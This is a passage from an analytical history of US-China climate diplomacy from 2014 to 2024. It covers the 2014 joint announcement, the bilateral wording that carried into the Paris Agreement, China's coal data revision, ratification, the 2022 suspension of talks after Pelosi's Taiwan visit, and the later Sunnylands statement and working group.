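The announcement raised Xi's standing. *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014), a post on the law firm blog Inside Energy & Environment, reports that American newspapers led with the climate targets, while the official People's Daily led with the two presidents' talks in general and put the targets on page 2. Beijing News left the details until page 8. The post concludes that the announcement mattered in China chiefly because it showed the country setting standards together with the United States. It predicts that Beijing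 will have less reason to oppose Washington in Paris just to prove its influence.

Xi also stood to gain at home. Smog was a serious political problem, and one study had linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Most of the pollution came from burning coal, so a plan to limit carbon dioxide would also help clean the air. Li Shuo, then a Greenpeace campaigner in Beijing, told Goodell that air and water pollution were more immediate concerns in China than climate change.

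### Would China have done it anyway?

Mitch McConnell, soon to be the Senate majority leader, was wrong in engineering terms when he complained that the agreement required China "to do nothing at all for 16 years" (quoted in Brookings' *The US-China Climate Deal*). Non-fossil sources supplied 9.8% of China's energy at the end of 2013, and no country can double that share in the final year alone, so China would have to build power stations throughout the period.

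A better version of the objection is that China promised only what forecasters already expected. *China's INDC*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce's Global Energy Institute, made this case by citing the International Energy Agency (IEA) and ExxonMobil. Other researchers expected emissions to peak much later. The table shows the main projections, with carbon dioxide in billions of tonnes a year. The 2030 figures for the MIT and Tsinghua University study come from the blog Stochastic Trend (2014). The survey of recent studies is from Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory with a research group on Chinese energy.

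| Projection | Peak year | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Tsinghua, no climate or energy policy after 2010 | None before 2050 | 16.5 in 2030 |
| MIT and Tsinghua, continued effort | About 2040 | 11.8 in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab survey, baseline scenarios | 2038–2040 | 12–15 |
| IEA, central forecast | Shortly after 2030 | Just over 10 |
| MIT and Tsinghua, accelerated effort | About 2030 | Not given |
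| Berkeley Lab survey, ambitious scenarios | 2025–2030 | 10–11 |
| ExxonMobil forecast | 2025 | 10.8 |

The projections differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about policy. The IEA's central forecast assumed that governments would carry out plans they had already announced, so a match with China's pledge doesn't show that emissions would have peaked without any effort. In the MIT and Tsinghua study, even the "continued effort" scenario included a carbon price of $26 a tonne in 2030, and emissions still rose until about 2040. Bringing the modelled peak forward to around 2030 required a price of $38 in 2030 and $115 in 2050, and the extra cost reached 2.6% of China's domestic consumption by mid-century. Lynn Price, who led the Berkeley Lab group, judged the 2030 date relatively ambitious.

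But there was respectable evidence on the other side. Hope cites an earlier Berkeley Lab study, from 2011, suggesting that economic trends might bring a peak between 2030 and 2035 whatever the government did. The China Academy of Social Sciences had just predicted that industrial emissions could peak around 2025 to 2030 as migration to the cities slowed. The White House itself expected China to beat the target and peak before 2030, citing China's economic reforms and air pollution plans.

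The objection is therefore about half right. Most of the projections imply that China needed substantial policies for its emissions to peak around 2030, but it had probably decided on many of those policies before it agreed to the announcement. Keck (2014) argued that China had outlined its plans in June and committed itself to nothing new in November. But the announcement made Xi the first Chinese leader to publicly endorse a specific date. Foreign governments could press him to meet it, although they could not enforce it.

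The more serious weakness was that China had not given the level at which its emissions would peak, as Price pointed out. It could have kept its promise with a peak of 10 billion tonnes or one of 15 billion, a difference about as large as the annual emissions of the United States. Xi did not promise an absolute limit on China's emissions until 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China's new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action*.

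The American target was not entirely new either. Hope found that it lay close to a straight line between the cuts Obama had already promised for 2020 and 2050. But it was more demanding than China's when measured against forecasts. A critic of the deal in Time estimated that cheap shale gas would cut American emissions by only 11% by 2025 without new climate policies. Opponents called the bargain one-sided for this reason, assuming that Obama had offered the American cut in return for the Chinese peak. But he was already writing the regulations and had reasons to continue whether or not China announced a target.

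### Did other countries follow?

Obama and Xi hoped to persuade other countries to announce ambitious targets, preferably by the end of March 2015. Stern believes they succeeded. He told NewsChina that the announcement was the single most important event before the Paris conference, and that more than 180 countries had submitted targets by the time it opened.

That number is weaker evidence than it seems. Governments had already agreed in Warsaw in 2013 that every country would prepare a target, and that those ready to do so would submit theirs by March 2015. A month before the Beijing announcement, the European Union had pledged to cut emissions by at least 40% from the 1990 level by 2030 (China Daily, *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan*, 2014). Few governments outside Europe met the March date, and China submitted its target at the end of June.

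Other countries did not simply copy the two pledges. According to Hope, the consultancy Climate Interactive calculated just after the announcement that the world would emit 2,500 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide if every developing country capped its emissions in 2030 and every developed country matched the American effort. But India, the most important test of whether developing countries would follow China, submitted a target in October 2015 that had no peak year. The announcement may have given hesitant governments more confidence that Paris would succeed, as Stern says, but one can't separate that effect from the effects of the UN timetable and the domestic pressure many of them already felt.

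The evidence is stronger for the UN conference in Lima in December 2014, where governments preparing a draft for Paris were again stuck on the duties of rich and poor countries. Christiana Figueres, then the UN's climate chief, recalled in The Diplomat's *John Kerry, Xie Zhenhua Exit Roles That Defined Generation of Climate Action* (2024) that Xie came to see her at three in the morning and urged her to use the US-China agreement to break the deadlock. She spent the next two hours going between the American and Chinese delegations until they had a deal.

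Darby's *Susan Biniaz talks to RTCC about six words* reports that the Lima conference ended 33 hours late with a text that included Biniaz's phrase. Biniaz said that there was no "one magic phrase" and that she had had many other options, so the conference might have reached agreement with different words. But the leading defender of the old division between countries and its leading opponent had both accepted this wording a month earlier, which gave it an advantage over a new proposal. Negotiators used it again in the Paris Agreement.

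## From the bilateral texts to the Paris Agreement, 2015–2016

The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, contains at least two formulas that American and Chinese officials had first agreed between themselves. One is Biniaz's wording on differentiation. Another, from a second statement by Obama and Xi in September 2015, sets out which countries may report on their emissions in less detail. Other governments supplied much of the rest, including the legal form and the 1.5°C goal.

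### Six words and their readers

The 2011 Durban decision that opened the Paris negotiations did not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities." *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015), a paper from the American climate policy institute C2ES, attributes this largely to disagreement over what the principle meant. A preliminary draft in Lima three years later also omitted it. Beijing Review (2014), a Chinese state magazine, called the principle a "red line" for many developing countries and reported that negotiators restored it by quoting the US-China announcement. China could therefore present the announcement's wording as having rescued the principle. The restored text repeated the principle word for word and added one clause.

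The Americans thought the extra clause was the important part. Stern (2018), in *The Paris Agreement and Its Future*, reads it as tying different treatment to countries' material circumstances, which change. He points out that China's emissions were about a third of America's in 1992 and about double America's by the time he was writing. Michael Jacobs (2014), a British climate policy specialist, concluded after Lima that the "firewall" between the two groups of countries had been breached. Common Dreams' *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (2015) shared that reading but did not welcome the change. It argued that the rich countries and the big emerging economies had both escaped responsibility, because no one in particular is responsible when everyone is.

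In *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, Biniaz (2016) lists the small drafting tools that climate negotiators use. One is "deliberate imprecision", which lets both sides keep their positions, much as her own phrase did.

The two governments used a similar method on aviation emissions in 2016. China wanted a resolution of the UN aviation body to mention developed countries "taking the lead", but the United States would not accept an instruction addressed only to those countries. They settled on a sentence that encouraged all states to volunteer for the scheme and noted as a fact that developed states had already volunteered and were taking the lead (Biniaz 2017, *I Beg to Differ*).

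### The September 2015 statement

Obama and Xi issued their second climate statement on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The full text, in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), repeats the differentiation formula and adds that differentiation should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". This vague wording allowed negotiators to treat targets, money and reporting separately, instead of dividing countries once for the whole treaty.

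Several of its provisions have close counterparts in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the official text of the treaty.

| Subject | Obama and Xi, September 2015 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | Different duties "in light of different national circumstances" | Different duties "in the light of different national circumstances" (Articles 2 and 4) |
| Reporting | "flexibility to those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities" | Flexibility for "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities" (Article 13) |
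| Money from countries outside the developed group | "encourage such support by other countries willing to do so" | Other countries "encouraged to provide or continue to provide such support voluntarily" (Article 9) |
| Long-term plans | "formulating and making available mid-century strategies" | Countries "should strive to formulate and communicate" long-term strategies (Article 4) |

Matching words don't prove who wrote them first, since many proposals were circulating that year. But Stern (2018), in *The future of the Paris climate regime*, says directly that the two governments first negotiated the reporting sentence for the September statement. Xie claims more broadly that the two joint statements added to the final text of the Agreement. Both men were describing their own work, but Li Shuo of Greenpeace, who was not, held a similar view. Two days before the conference ended, he predicted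 in a ChinaFile discussion with the journalist Isabel Hilton that the outcome would bear "a strong U.S.-China mark".

The September statement also described some of the domestic policies behind the 2014 pledges. Obama had just completed the Clean Power Plan, with a target of cutting power-sector carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. Xi promised a national carbon market in 2017, covering power, steel, chemicals, building materials, paper and nonferrous metals. In such a market, companies need permits for their emissions, and those that can cut emissions cheaply can sell spare permits to those that can't. Obama had tried to create a US carbon market in his first term, but the bill died in the Senate.

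China had been running seven pilot carbon markets in cities and provinces for two to three years. *China and the United States Extend Cooperation on Climate Change* (Stowe, 2015) quotes Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, who called the timetable for a national market ambitious. It proved too ambitious. National trading began only in July 2021, and at first it covered only power companies.

The United States reaffirmed a pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, a UN fund for climate projects in developing countries. China announced 20 billion yuan, then worth about $3.1 billion, for its own separate fund to help other developing countries. The nearly equal sums suited a joint appearance, and China could give as much as the United States through its own fund without accepting a developed country's obligation to pay. The statement left developed countries responsible for the goal of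 $100 billion a year by 2020.

### How the Paris system works

Each country must submit a climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years. Countries choose what to pledge, but each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Between rounds, governments conduct a "global stocktake" to assess whether their combined efforts are enough to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to reach net zero emissions in the second half of the century. They held the first in 2023. The result is meant to inform the next pledges, though nobody can require a particular country to make up any shortfall.

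The binding duties concern procedure. A country breaks the Agreement if it never submits a pledge, but not if it submits one, makes a real effort, reports properly and still misses its target. Under Article 4, countries must also try to achieve their pledges, since they "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with that aim. A committee of experts oversees compliance, but it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

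Stern, who was at Kyoto, recalled in Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015) that the United States, Japan and the European Union had essentially bargained over one another's targets there. He thought 195 countries could not set their targets that way. The Americans instead pressed for countries to publish their proposed targets months before Paris, so that other governments, journalists and researchers could criticise the weak ones.

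Stern also argues that binding targets with penalties would have been lower, because governments would have promised only what they were sure of achieving. That is plausible, and few governments would have accepted such targets anyway. But the argument relies on governments caring enough about their reputations to raise weak pledges later. The early figures he gave in support also made progress look greater by comparing projections based on different assumptions. Both came from the research group Climate Action Tracker. Its 2014 projection of 3.6°C of warming was based on policies already in place, whereas its October 2015 projection of 2.7°C assumed that governments would keep all their new promises.

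The ideas behind this system came from countries other than the United States and China. Stern credits Australia with first proposing a version of the self-chosen targets in 2009, and New Zealand with the mixture of binding procedure and non-binding targets. Other countries also shaped the temperature goal. The September statement by the United States and China mentions only 2°C, while the Agreement also commits governments to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, which small island states had demanded. Hilton reported that China had sometimes sided in private with Saudi Arabia against the lower figure, but Li Shuo thought this oversimplified China's position.

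At a preparatory meeting in October, the large bloc of developing countries united against much of what the Americans wanted, and its more ambitious members kept quiet. The European Union and the Marshall Islands then, with American help, revived an older alliance of rich and vulnerable countries. Stern told Brookings that well over 100 countries eventually associated themselves with it. Agreement between the two biggest emitters was not enough, because the conference decided by consensus.

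### "Shall" and "should"

On the afternoon of 12 December, the American delegation read the final draft and found the word "shall" in Article 4, paragraph 4, where earlier drafts had said that developed countries "should" continue taking the lead by adopting absolute emission targets for their whole economies. In treaty language, "shall" creates a legal duty, while "should" is a recommendation. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*, quotes Kerry's response: "We cannot do this, and we will not do this."

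His difficulty was that a binding duty to adopt emission targets would have needed the Senate's approval. Just Security, an American law blog, noted that the Agreement had neither two-thirds support in the Senate nor a majority in both houses of Congress. An American president can join some international agreements without a new vote if existing treaties and domestic law give him enough authority. But the Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention on the understanding that any later agreement with binding emission targets would come back to it. A duty to report was easier to accept, because the convention already required the United States to publish its emissions. Even the duty to provide money in Article 9 is worded as a continuation of "existing obligations under the Convention".

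The European Union and many developing countries were still pushing for a legally binding deal in November, when Kerry said that Paris would not produce a treaty. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and president of the conference, suggested that Kerry was perhaps "confused", according to Fortune (2015). The 195 other parties had to work around the lack of votes for a treaty in the US Senate.

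China helped get the word changed. A senior Chinese negotiator talked to Venezuela's delegation on the floor of the hall, and Xie conferred with Kerry, Stern and Fabius near the stage. Stern said the Chinese had been "completely joined at the hip" with the Americans on this paragraph in earlier talks. Deborah Seligsohn, a specialist on Chinese environmental policy who took part in the discussion with Hilton, saw a change since Copenhagen, where Wen Jiabao could not depart from the position his government had approved in advance. In Paris the Chinese delegation could consult Xi, who also spoke to Obama by phone.

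After a delay of about 90 minutes, a clerk read out the change among a list of typographical corrections, and Fabius brought down the gavel at 7:26 p.m. Raman and Chiew, in *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute ‘technical corrections’*, reported unease about this procedure. Gurdial Singh Nijar, a Malaysian who spoke for a group of developing countries, told Friedman that "shall" had been a "super red line" for his side, and that the United States gets what it wants. The earlier drafts support Stern's account that the word was a clerical error, but correcting it was still a substantive gain for Washington. In the mistaken version, rich countries "shall" act and poor countries "should", and the different verbs would have restored the old division between them.

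The legal form that avoided a Senate vote also made the American commitment easier to reverse. Five days after the conference, Stern said he would be "stunned" if a later administration walked away from the agreement. In June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw.

### Reports, reviewers and coal

Members of Congress also influenced the rules on reporting, but here they wanted more obligations. When Stern took office in 2009, members, including Democrats, told him that without strong reporting they would doubt whether China was keeping its promises. At Copenhagen, China accepted "international consultations and analysis" of its reports. But the resulting system held developed countries to a strict standard and all developing countries to a lenient one, whether or not they were capable of more.

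Article 13 replaced it with common duties. Every country must publish an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress on its pledge. Technical experts review the report, and other governments can question the country about it. The flexibility clause from the September statement applies only to developing countries "that need it", so a government with a large statistical service should find flexibility harder to claim.

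China agreed to have its reports reviewed, but not to inspections. The reviewers examine a government's submissions, check whether it followed the guidelines and identify where it could improve. They cannot enter a power station on their own authority or rule that a target is too low. Article 13 requires them to work in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", which is close to the terms on which China had accepted any review in 2009. China's main concession was to move towards the same reporting standard as the United States.

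The methods behind China's figures were already a problem. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University specialist on Chinese energy, said in the discussion with Hilton that China calculated its non-fossil energy target by a method that no other country used and that Chinese policy documents did not explain clearly. A foreign reader could therefore see the 20% target without knowing what China was counting.

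A much larger correction followed after China's National Bureau of Statistics found, through a 2013 economic census, that it had been missing coal burned by smaller companies and factories. The bureau raised its estimate of China's coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%, an increase equal to more than 70% of the coal that the United States burned in a year. The New York Times reported the revised figures on 3 November 2015, less than four weeks before the Paris conference opened.

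This episode can be read in China's favour, because its own statisticians found the error and published figures that made the country look worse, though no treaty obliged them to. But they had been undercounting coal since 2000, and no international review had corrected the error. Outsiders had a warning in 2012, when Dabo Guan and other researchers added up the energy statistics of China's provinces and got 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide for 2010 than the national statistics implied. The researchers could show that the two sets of official figures were inconsistent, but not which was right.

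The revision also showed that the form of a pledge affects how vulnerable it is to changes in the data. China had promised that its emissions would peak around 2030 but had not said at what level, so finding that it had burned more coal did not endanger that promise. The revision mattered more for its pledge to cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 60–65% from the 2005 level by 2030. The bureau had raised its figures most for recent years, which made progress since 2005 look smaller. The kind of air sampling that exposed the CFC-11 emissions could not easily verify China's figures, because carbon dioxide has large natural sources and every country emits it legally.

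In 2018, while governments were negotiating the detailed rules, some developing countries challenged the compromise on flexibility as well, again asking for separate guidelines. Stern told Dialogue Earth that this would mean "renegotiating what has been agreed in Paris". Governments agreed on common rules at the end of that year. Each developing country decides whether it needs flexibility, but it must explain why and estimate how long it will take to improve. The first reports under these rules were not due until the end of 2024, a year after the first global stocktake.

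### Hangzhou and the 55% threshold

The Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Neither a few large emitters nor many small countries could therefore bring it into force alone. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar double threshold and, with the United States out, came into force more than seven years after it was adopted.

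In March 2016 Obama and Xi announced that their countries would sign the Paris Agreement in April and join it as early as possible that year. On 3 September, the day before the G20 summit opened in Hangzhou, they together handed UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon the documents for joining. China's legislature had just approved ratification. Obama used acceptance, which the Agreement also allows, and did not seek the Senate's approval.

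Before that day, the 24 parties that had joined accounted for about 1% of emissions. China added 20.09% and the United States 17.89%, bringing the total to 39%. The two countries had supplied more than two-thirds of the emissions required for the Agreement to take effect. If both had stayed out, the rest of the world would have had only 62%, and a refusal by Russia, with 7.5%, would have been enough to keep the Agreement from taking effect.

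China's percentage was based on its emissions in 2005, because the Agreement used the latest figure that each country had submitted to the UN by December 2015. Alex Wang, a law professor who took part in the discussion with Hilton, put China's actual share in 2015 at nearly 30%.

The remaining countries now had a reason to hurry, since those that had not joined when the Agreement took effect would have no vote at the first meeting of its members. Thirty-one more joined at a UN ceremony on 21 September. India, with about 4% of emissions, followed on 2 October, and three days later the European Union and several of its members took the total past 55%. The Agreement came into force 30 days later, on 4 November 2016, four days before Americans elected Trump. Under its withdrawal rules, the United States could not leave for another four years.

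## The 2022 suspension and the return to talks, 2021–2024

When Joe Biden took office in January 2021, he made Kerry his climate envoy, and Xie soon returned as China's. The Trump administration had dropped the 2013 working group, but the two men had negotiated together for years, and they met about 30 times in 2021, mostly by video. But from the first week, their governments disagreed about whether they could keep climate talks separate from their other disputes.

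### The oasis argument

Kerry set two conditions for working with China again, according to the Asia Society, an American organisation that promotes ties with Asia. China had to do more to cut emissions before 2030, and both governments had to treat climate as a "standalone" issue, separate from human rights, intellectual property and the South China Sea. The second condition probably also reassured Americans who feared that Kerry would go easy on Beijing to get a climate deal. On 27 January he said none of these disputes would be "traded for anything that has to do with climate".

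Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, rejected the idea a day later. He said that cooperation on particular subjects was not a greenhouse flower that could bloom "despite winter chill", and that nobody should expect China's support while interfering in its domestic affairs (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

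Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the best-known version of this argument on 1 September, speaking by video link to Kerry, who was in Tianjin for talks with Xie. Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an oasis in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) adds that he asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat and to act on China's "two lists" and "three bottom lines". The lists set out complaints about American policy, and the bottom lines were demands that the United States not challenge China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty. Kerry replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to Stanway's Reuters report, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics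 out* (2021).

Wang was practising linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on another. A climate envoy could not give him what he asked for. Shi argued in *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post column, that Beijing saw climate as one part of a grand bargain, while the Biden administration refused to make concessions on other subjects in return for climate progress.

China still acted on climate that year despite the dispute. It ratified the Kigali Amendment, and Xi promised to stop building coal power stations abroad. Li Shuo of Greenpeace thought talks with the Americans had partly influenced the decision on overseas coal. Xi could announce it as a Chinese policy, without appearing to have accepted Kerry's terms.

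### The Glasgow declaration

On 10 November 2021, in the last days of the UN climate conference in Glasgow, Kerry and Xie surprised other delegations with a joint declaration. It gave the conference some momentum and helped both governments. Xi had faced criticism for staying away and offering no stronger 2030 target, while Biden needed a sign that China would do more this decade (Wang and Woodroofe 2021, *ASPI Note*).

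Most of the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) restates existing policies or lists subjects for cooperation, such as electricity grids, recycling and illegal deforestation. The United States repeated its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035. China said it would "phase down coal consumption" during its 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, and would try to speed this up. Both governments intended to submit their 2035 targets in 2025.

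The most specific new promise was about methane, which leaks from coal mines, gas wells, farms and landfills. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting emissions of it slows warming quickly. China intended to produce a "comprehensive and ambitious" national methane plan before the next UN conference, COP27, in November 2022. It did not join the Global Methane Pledge, which about 100 other countries had signed.

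The two governments also promised to set up a Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s, which would "meet regularly" to compare policies, choose projects and review progress on the declaration. The idea came partly from unofficial talks in 2020, when the Asia Society brought together Xie, Podesta and other American and Chinese experts, who recommended reviving the Obama-era group.

Nine months later the new group had still not met. Preparations took until the summer of 2022, and its first official meeting was due in September. Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* reports, citing people who knew about the talks, that the agenda was likely to include methane, clean electricity and forests, which the Americans had pushed for, and action by cities, which the Chinese had pushed for.

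### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and had warned her not to go. China had reacted fairly mildly when Newt Gingrich visited as Speaker in 1997, but this time its forces held large exercises and fired missiles over the island.

On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2022) announced eight further countermeasures. It cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings on military safety at sea. It suspended the climate talks, along with cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, and drugs. About a week earlier, Biden and Xi had personally endorsed the work of their climate envoys, according to Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society in Dialogue Earth's *Roundtable*.

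The ministry's choice of words did not reliably indicate how long a channel would stay closed, although the military talks, which it "cancelled" rather than "suspended", did take longest to resume. The table's climate dates come from news reports, and the other dates come from Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*.

| Channel | Status in August 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|
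| Climate talks | Suspended | Formal talks resumed in November 2022 |
| Cooperation against drugs | Suspended | Biden and Xi agreed to resume it in November 2023 |
| Meetings on safety at sea | Cancelled | Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in November 2023 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | Officials met in January 2024 |
| Theatre commanders' talks | Cancelled | Commanders spoke in September 2024 |

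The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called the climate suspension a legitimate countermeasure and said China would remain active in multilateral climate work. E&E News quoted Kerry's statement that suspending cooperation "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world".

Woodroofe saw a change in Beijing's approach, from keeping climate separate from other disputes to treating it like any other issue. China had let climate talks continue through earlier disputes, but Zhao and Wang Yi had both warned in 2021 that it would not always do so. China acted on that warning when it suspended the talks.

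### What contact continued

All the meetings planned for September were called off, including those for specialists. Podesta, who was then outside government, had suspected that technical discussions on subjects such as methane might continue.

Kerry and Xie kept in touch privately during the suspension, but their accounts differ. Kerry said he had sent texts and emails that went unanswered. Xie told Bloomberg that they had exchanged eight emails and that he was the one who restarted their private talks (*US, China meet for climate talks as Xie says door is open*). Both accounts could be true if Xie was slow to reply. Xie also told reporters that unofficial exchanges had never stopped (S&P Global, 2022). Eight emails in three months were enough to maintain a 25-year friendship, but the two men had met more than twice a month the year before.

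By early November both envoys were in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, for COP27, where they held informal consultations. Kerry had already said that formal talks could resume only if Biden and Xi decided it, according to E&E News' *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. The presidents met in Bali on 14 November, before the G20 summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) says they agreed to "empower key senior officials" to maintain communication on climate, debt relief, health and food security. Biden told Xi that the American one-China policy had not changed, and he objected to China's pressure on Taiwan. The American readout mentions no concession on Taiwan in return for the climate talks.

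Within two days, Kerry confirmed to CNN that formal talks had restarted, saying "Yes, we are talking" (CNN's *Kerry* (2022)). Xie called their discussions "very constructive" (AFP's *China's climate envoy praises constructive US talks* (2022)). The formal suspension had lasted just over three months.

### From Bali to Sunnylands

Negotiators were allowed to talk again, but their work did not resume right away. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed its territory, and relations worsened again. Kerry did not hold substantive talks in Beijing until July, after Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had visited.

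Kerry spent three days there, negotiating with Xie and meeting Premier Li Qiang, Vice-President Han Zheng and Wang Yi. Li spoke of "pragmatic institutionalized cooperation". *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, took this as a possible hint about the working group. Wang repeated that climate could not be separated from the wider relationship. Xi did not meet Kerry. During the visit, Xi told a national conference that China alone would decide the pace and intensity of its emission cuts and would "never be influenced by others". Kerry left without an agreement and said he had come to "unstick" the talks.

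The next summit provided a deadline, much as APEC had in 2014. Biden and Xi were to meet near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, during that year's APEC meeting. California Governor Gavin Newsom travelled to China in October to discuss climate. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* lists his trip among the steps that led to the agreement. Kerry and Xie then met from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, the estate where Obama and Xi had agreed on HFCs ten years earlier. China published its methane plan as the talks ended, a year later than it had intended at Glasgow.

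The two governments issued the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023) on 14 November, the day before the presidents met. Its main institutional promise was to start the working group they had promised in 2021. Each country would also advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030, according to S&P Global (2023). A technical group would develop methane measures and targets for the two countries' 2035 climate pledges.

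The most important passage said that both countries intended to expand renewables enough to "accelerate the substitution for coal, oil and gas generation". Sun (2023) noted in *Why renewed China-US cooperation bodes well for climate action* that this stopped short of an explicit promise to end fossil fuel use. But it gave Kerry and Xie language that both governments had approved two weeks before COP28 in Dubai, where countries were to complete the first global stocktake. Wang and Bland credit the envoys with getting some of it into the stocktake's outcome, so agreeing on language before a summit, which had helped before Paris, still worked in 2023.

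### The working group in 2024

In early 2024, Podesta replaced Kerry, and Liu Zhenmin, a former vice foreign minister, replaced Xie. The change tested how far the channel depended on Kerry and Xie's friendship, although the Chinese side already knew Podesta from 2014 and the unofficial talks of 2020.

Podesta and Liu led a meeting of the working group in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024, two and a half years after Glasgow. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* lists its topics as the energy transition, methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide, recycling and the efficient use of resources, deforestation, and action by states, provinces and cities. The officials planned to exchange technical advice on their 2035 targets and on measuring methane. A conference for local governments followed in Berkeley, California, at the end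 of May.

The group met again in Beijing from 4 to 6 September. According to the official account carried by Publicnow (2024), it discussed how each country was working toward its 2030 target and preparing the next one. These were regular meetings with named chairs and a set agenda, as the governments had promised in 2021. They came near the end of Biden's term, so the group had only a few months before the US election to produce results.

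Neither meeting produced a new national target. In the May readout, both sides repeated their Glasgow positions on coal and clean power and promised more exchanges about them. They also "noted with interest" a UN system that uses satellites to find large methane leaks and alert the governments concerned, but this wording did not commit either country to respond to an alert.

### Where the talks stalled

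The two governments lost more than a year of organised work to the suspension, but it explains only some of what they failed to agree on. On coal, the main obstacle was that China wanted a secure electricity supply and got about 65% of its power from coal. Drought had cut hydropower output in 2022 and caused shortages, and hydropower output fell by nearly 23% in the first half of 2023, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023). Generation from thermal plants, mostly coal, rose by 7.5% to help fill the gap. In 2022 the government had issued more permits for new coal plants than in any year since 2015. Xie defended the new plants as necessary for 1.4 billion people and cited Xi's principle of building the new energy system before dismantling the old one.

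Better relations would probably not have changed China's coal policy. Three days after the US-China joint declaration at Glasgow, China and India were isolated in the closing session over the conference's wording on coal. Greenpeace's *China's power transition in next five years* reports that the main purpose of recently permitted coal plants was still "ensuring power supply". Climate Analytics' *What is China's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* says the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 aims for coal consumption to peak, although China had promised at Glasgow to phase down coal during those years.

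Domestic politics did more to limit the size of the national targets. China's economy was recovering slowly after the pandemic, and Xi had publicly ruled out changing his plans under foreign influence. Kerry's public demand for stronger action made a concession harder, because any new target would have looked like giving in to American pressure. The Americans had also pressed China to go further in 2014, but in private. American politics also gave Chinese negotiators reason for caution. In 2021 and 2023 they reminded Kerry that the United States had already left the Paris Agreement once, and they could not assume that the next president would keep Biden's promises.

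The United States and China had conflicting interests over whether China should be obliged, like a developed country, to give money to poorer countries. The Americans wanted China to contribute to a new fund for countries suffering climate damage, but China said it would not. As in 2015, it preferred to help other developing countries voluntarily, and Xie said in 2022 that it had already given 2 billion yuan, about $279 million. He could also point out that rich countries had not yet delivered the $100 billion a year they had promised at Copenhagen. When asked whether the Americans had raised the new fund with him, he suggested they might be too embarrassed to do so.

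The United States also tied clean technology to security. American and Chinese researchers had once worked together on clean energy, but CSIS judged in 2023 that such cooperation was "no longer on the table" because of American worries about technological competition and dependence on Chinese supply chains. Those worries had some basis, since China accounted for more than 75% of the world's solar output, and they had strong domestic political support. But they meant that the United States was asking China to keep climate separate from security while refusing to do so itself on solar panels and batteries. American chip controls create a similar difficulty for AI talks.

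On 14 May 2024, five days after the working group's Washington meeting, Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100% and doubled the tariff on solar cells to 50%. The group still met in Beijing that September. China was evidently willing to continue the talks despite some American measures it disliked, even one aimed directly at climate technology.

Methane looked like the most promising subject, and the Americans had pressed China on it since 2021, but China's 2023 methane plan set no target for total emissions. The suspension probably contributed to the delay by cancelling the meetings where officials were to discuss measurement and controls, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a target. Coal mining is China's largest source of methane, so a strict limit would have affected the industry it was relying on for energy security. Officials also needed better measurements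 before they could set a credible target. The Sunnylands promise to develop methane targets for 2035 moved that decision to the next round of pledges.

### Useful leverage, or cheap to give up?

Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown specialist on Chinese energy, told E&E News that Beijing was looking for measures that "would actually sting". Climate was one of Biden's priorities, and Kerry was the most prominent member of his administration working with China. On this view, Beijing targeted the climate talks because the Americans were keen on them. Shattuck, a programme manager at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, applies the same explanation to cooperation on drugs, where Washington wanted China's help against fentanyl.

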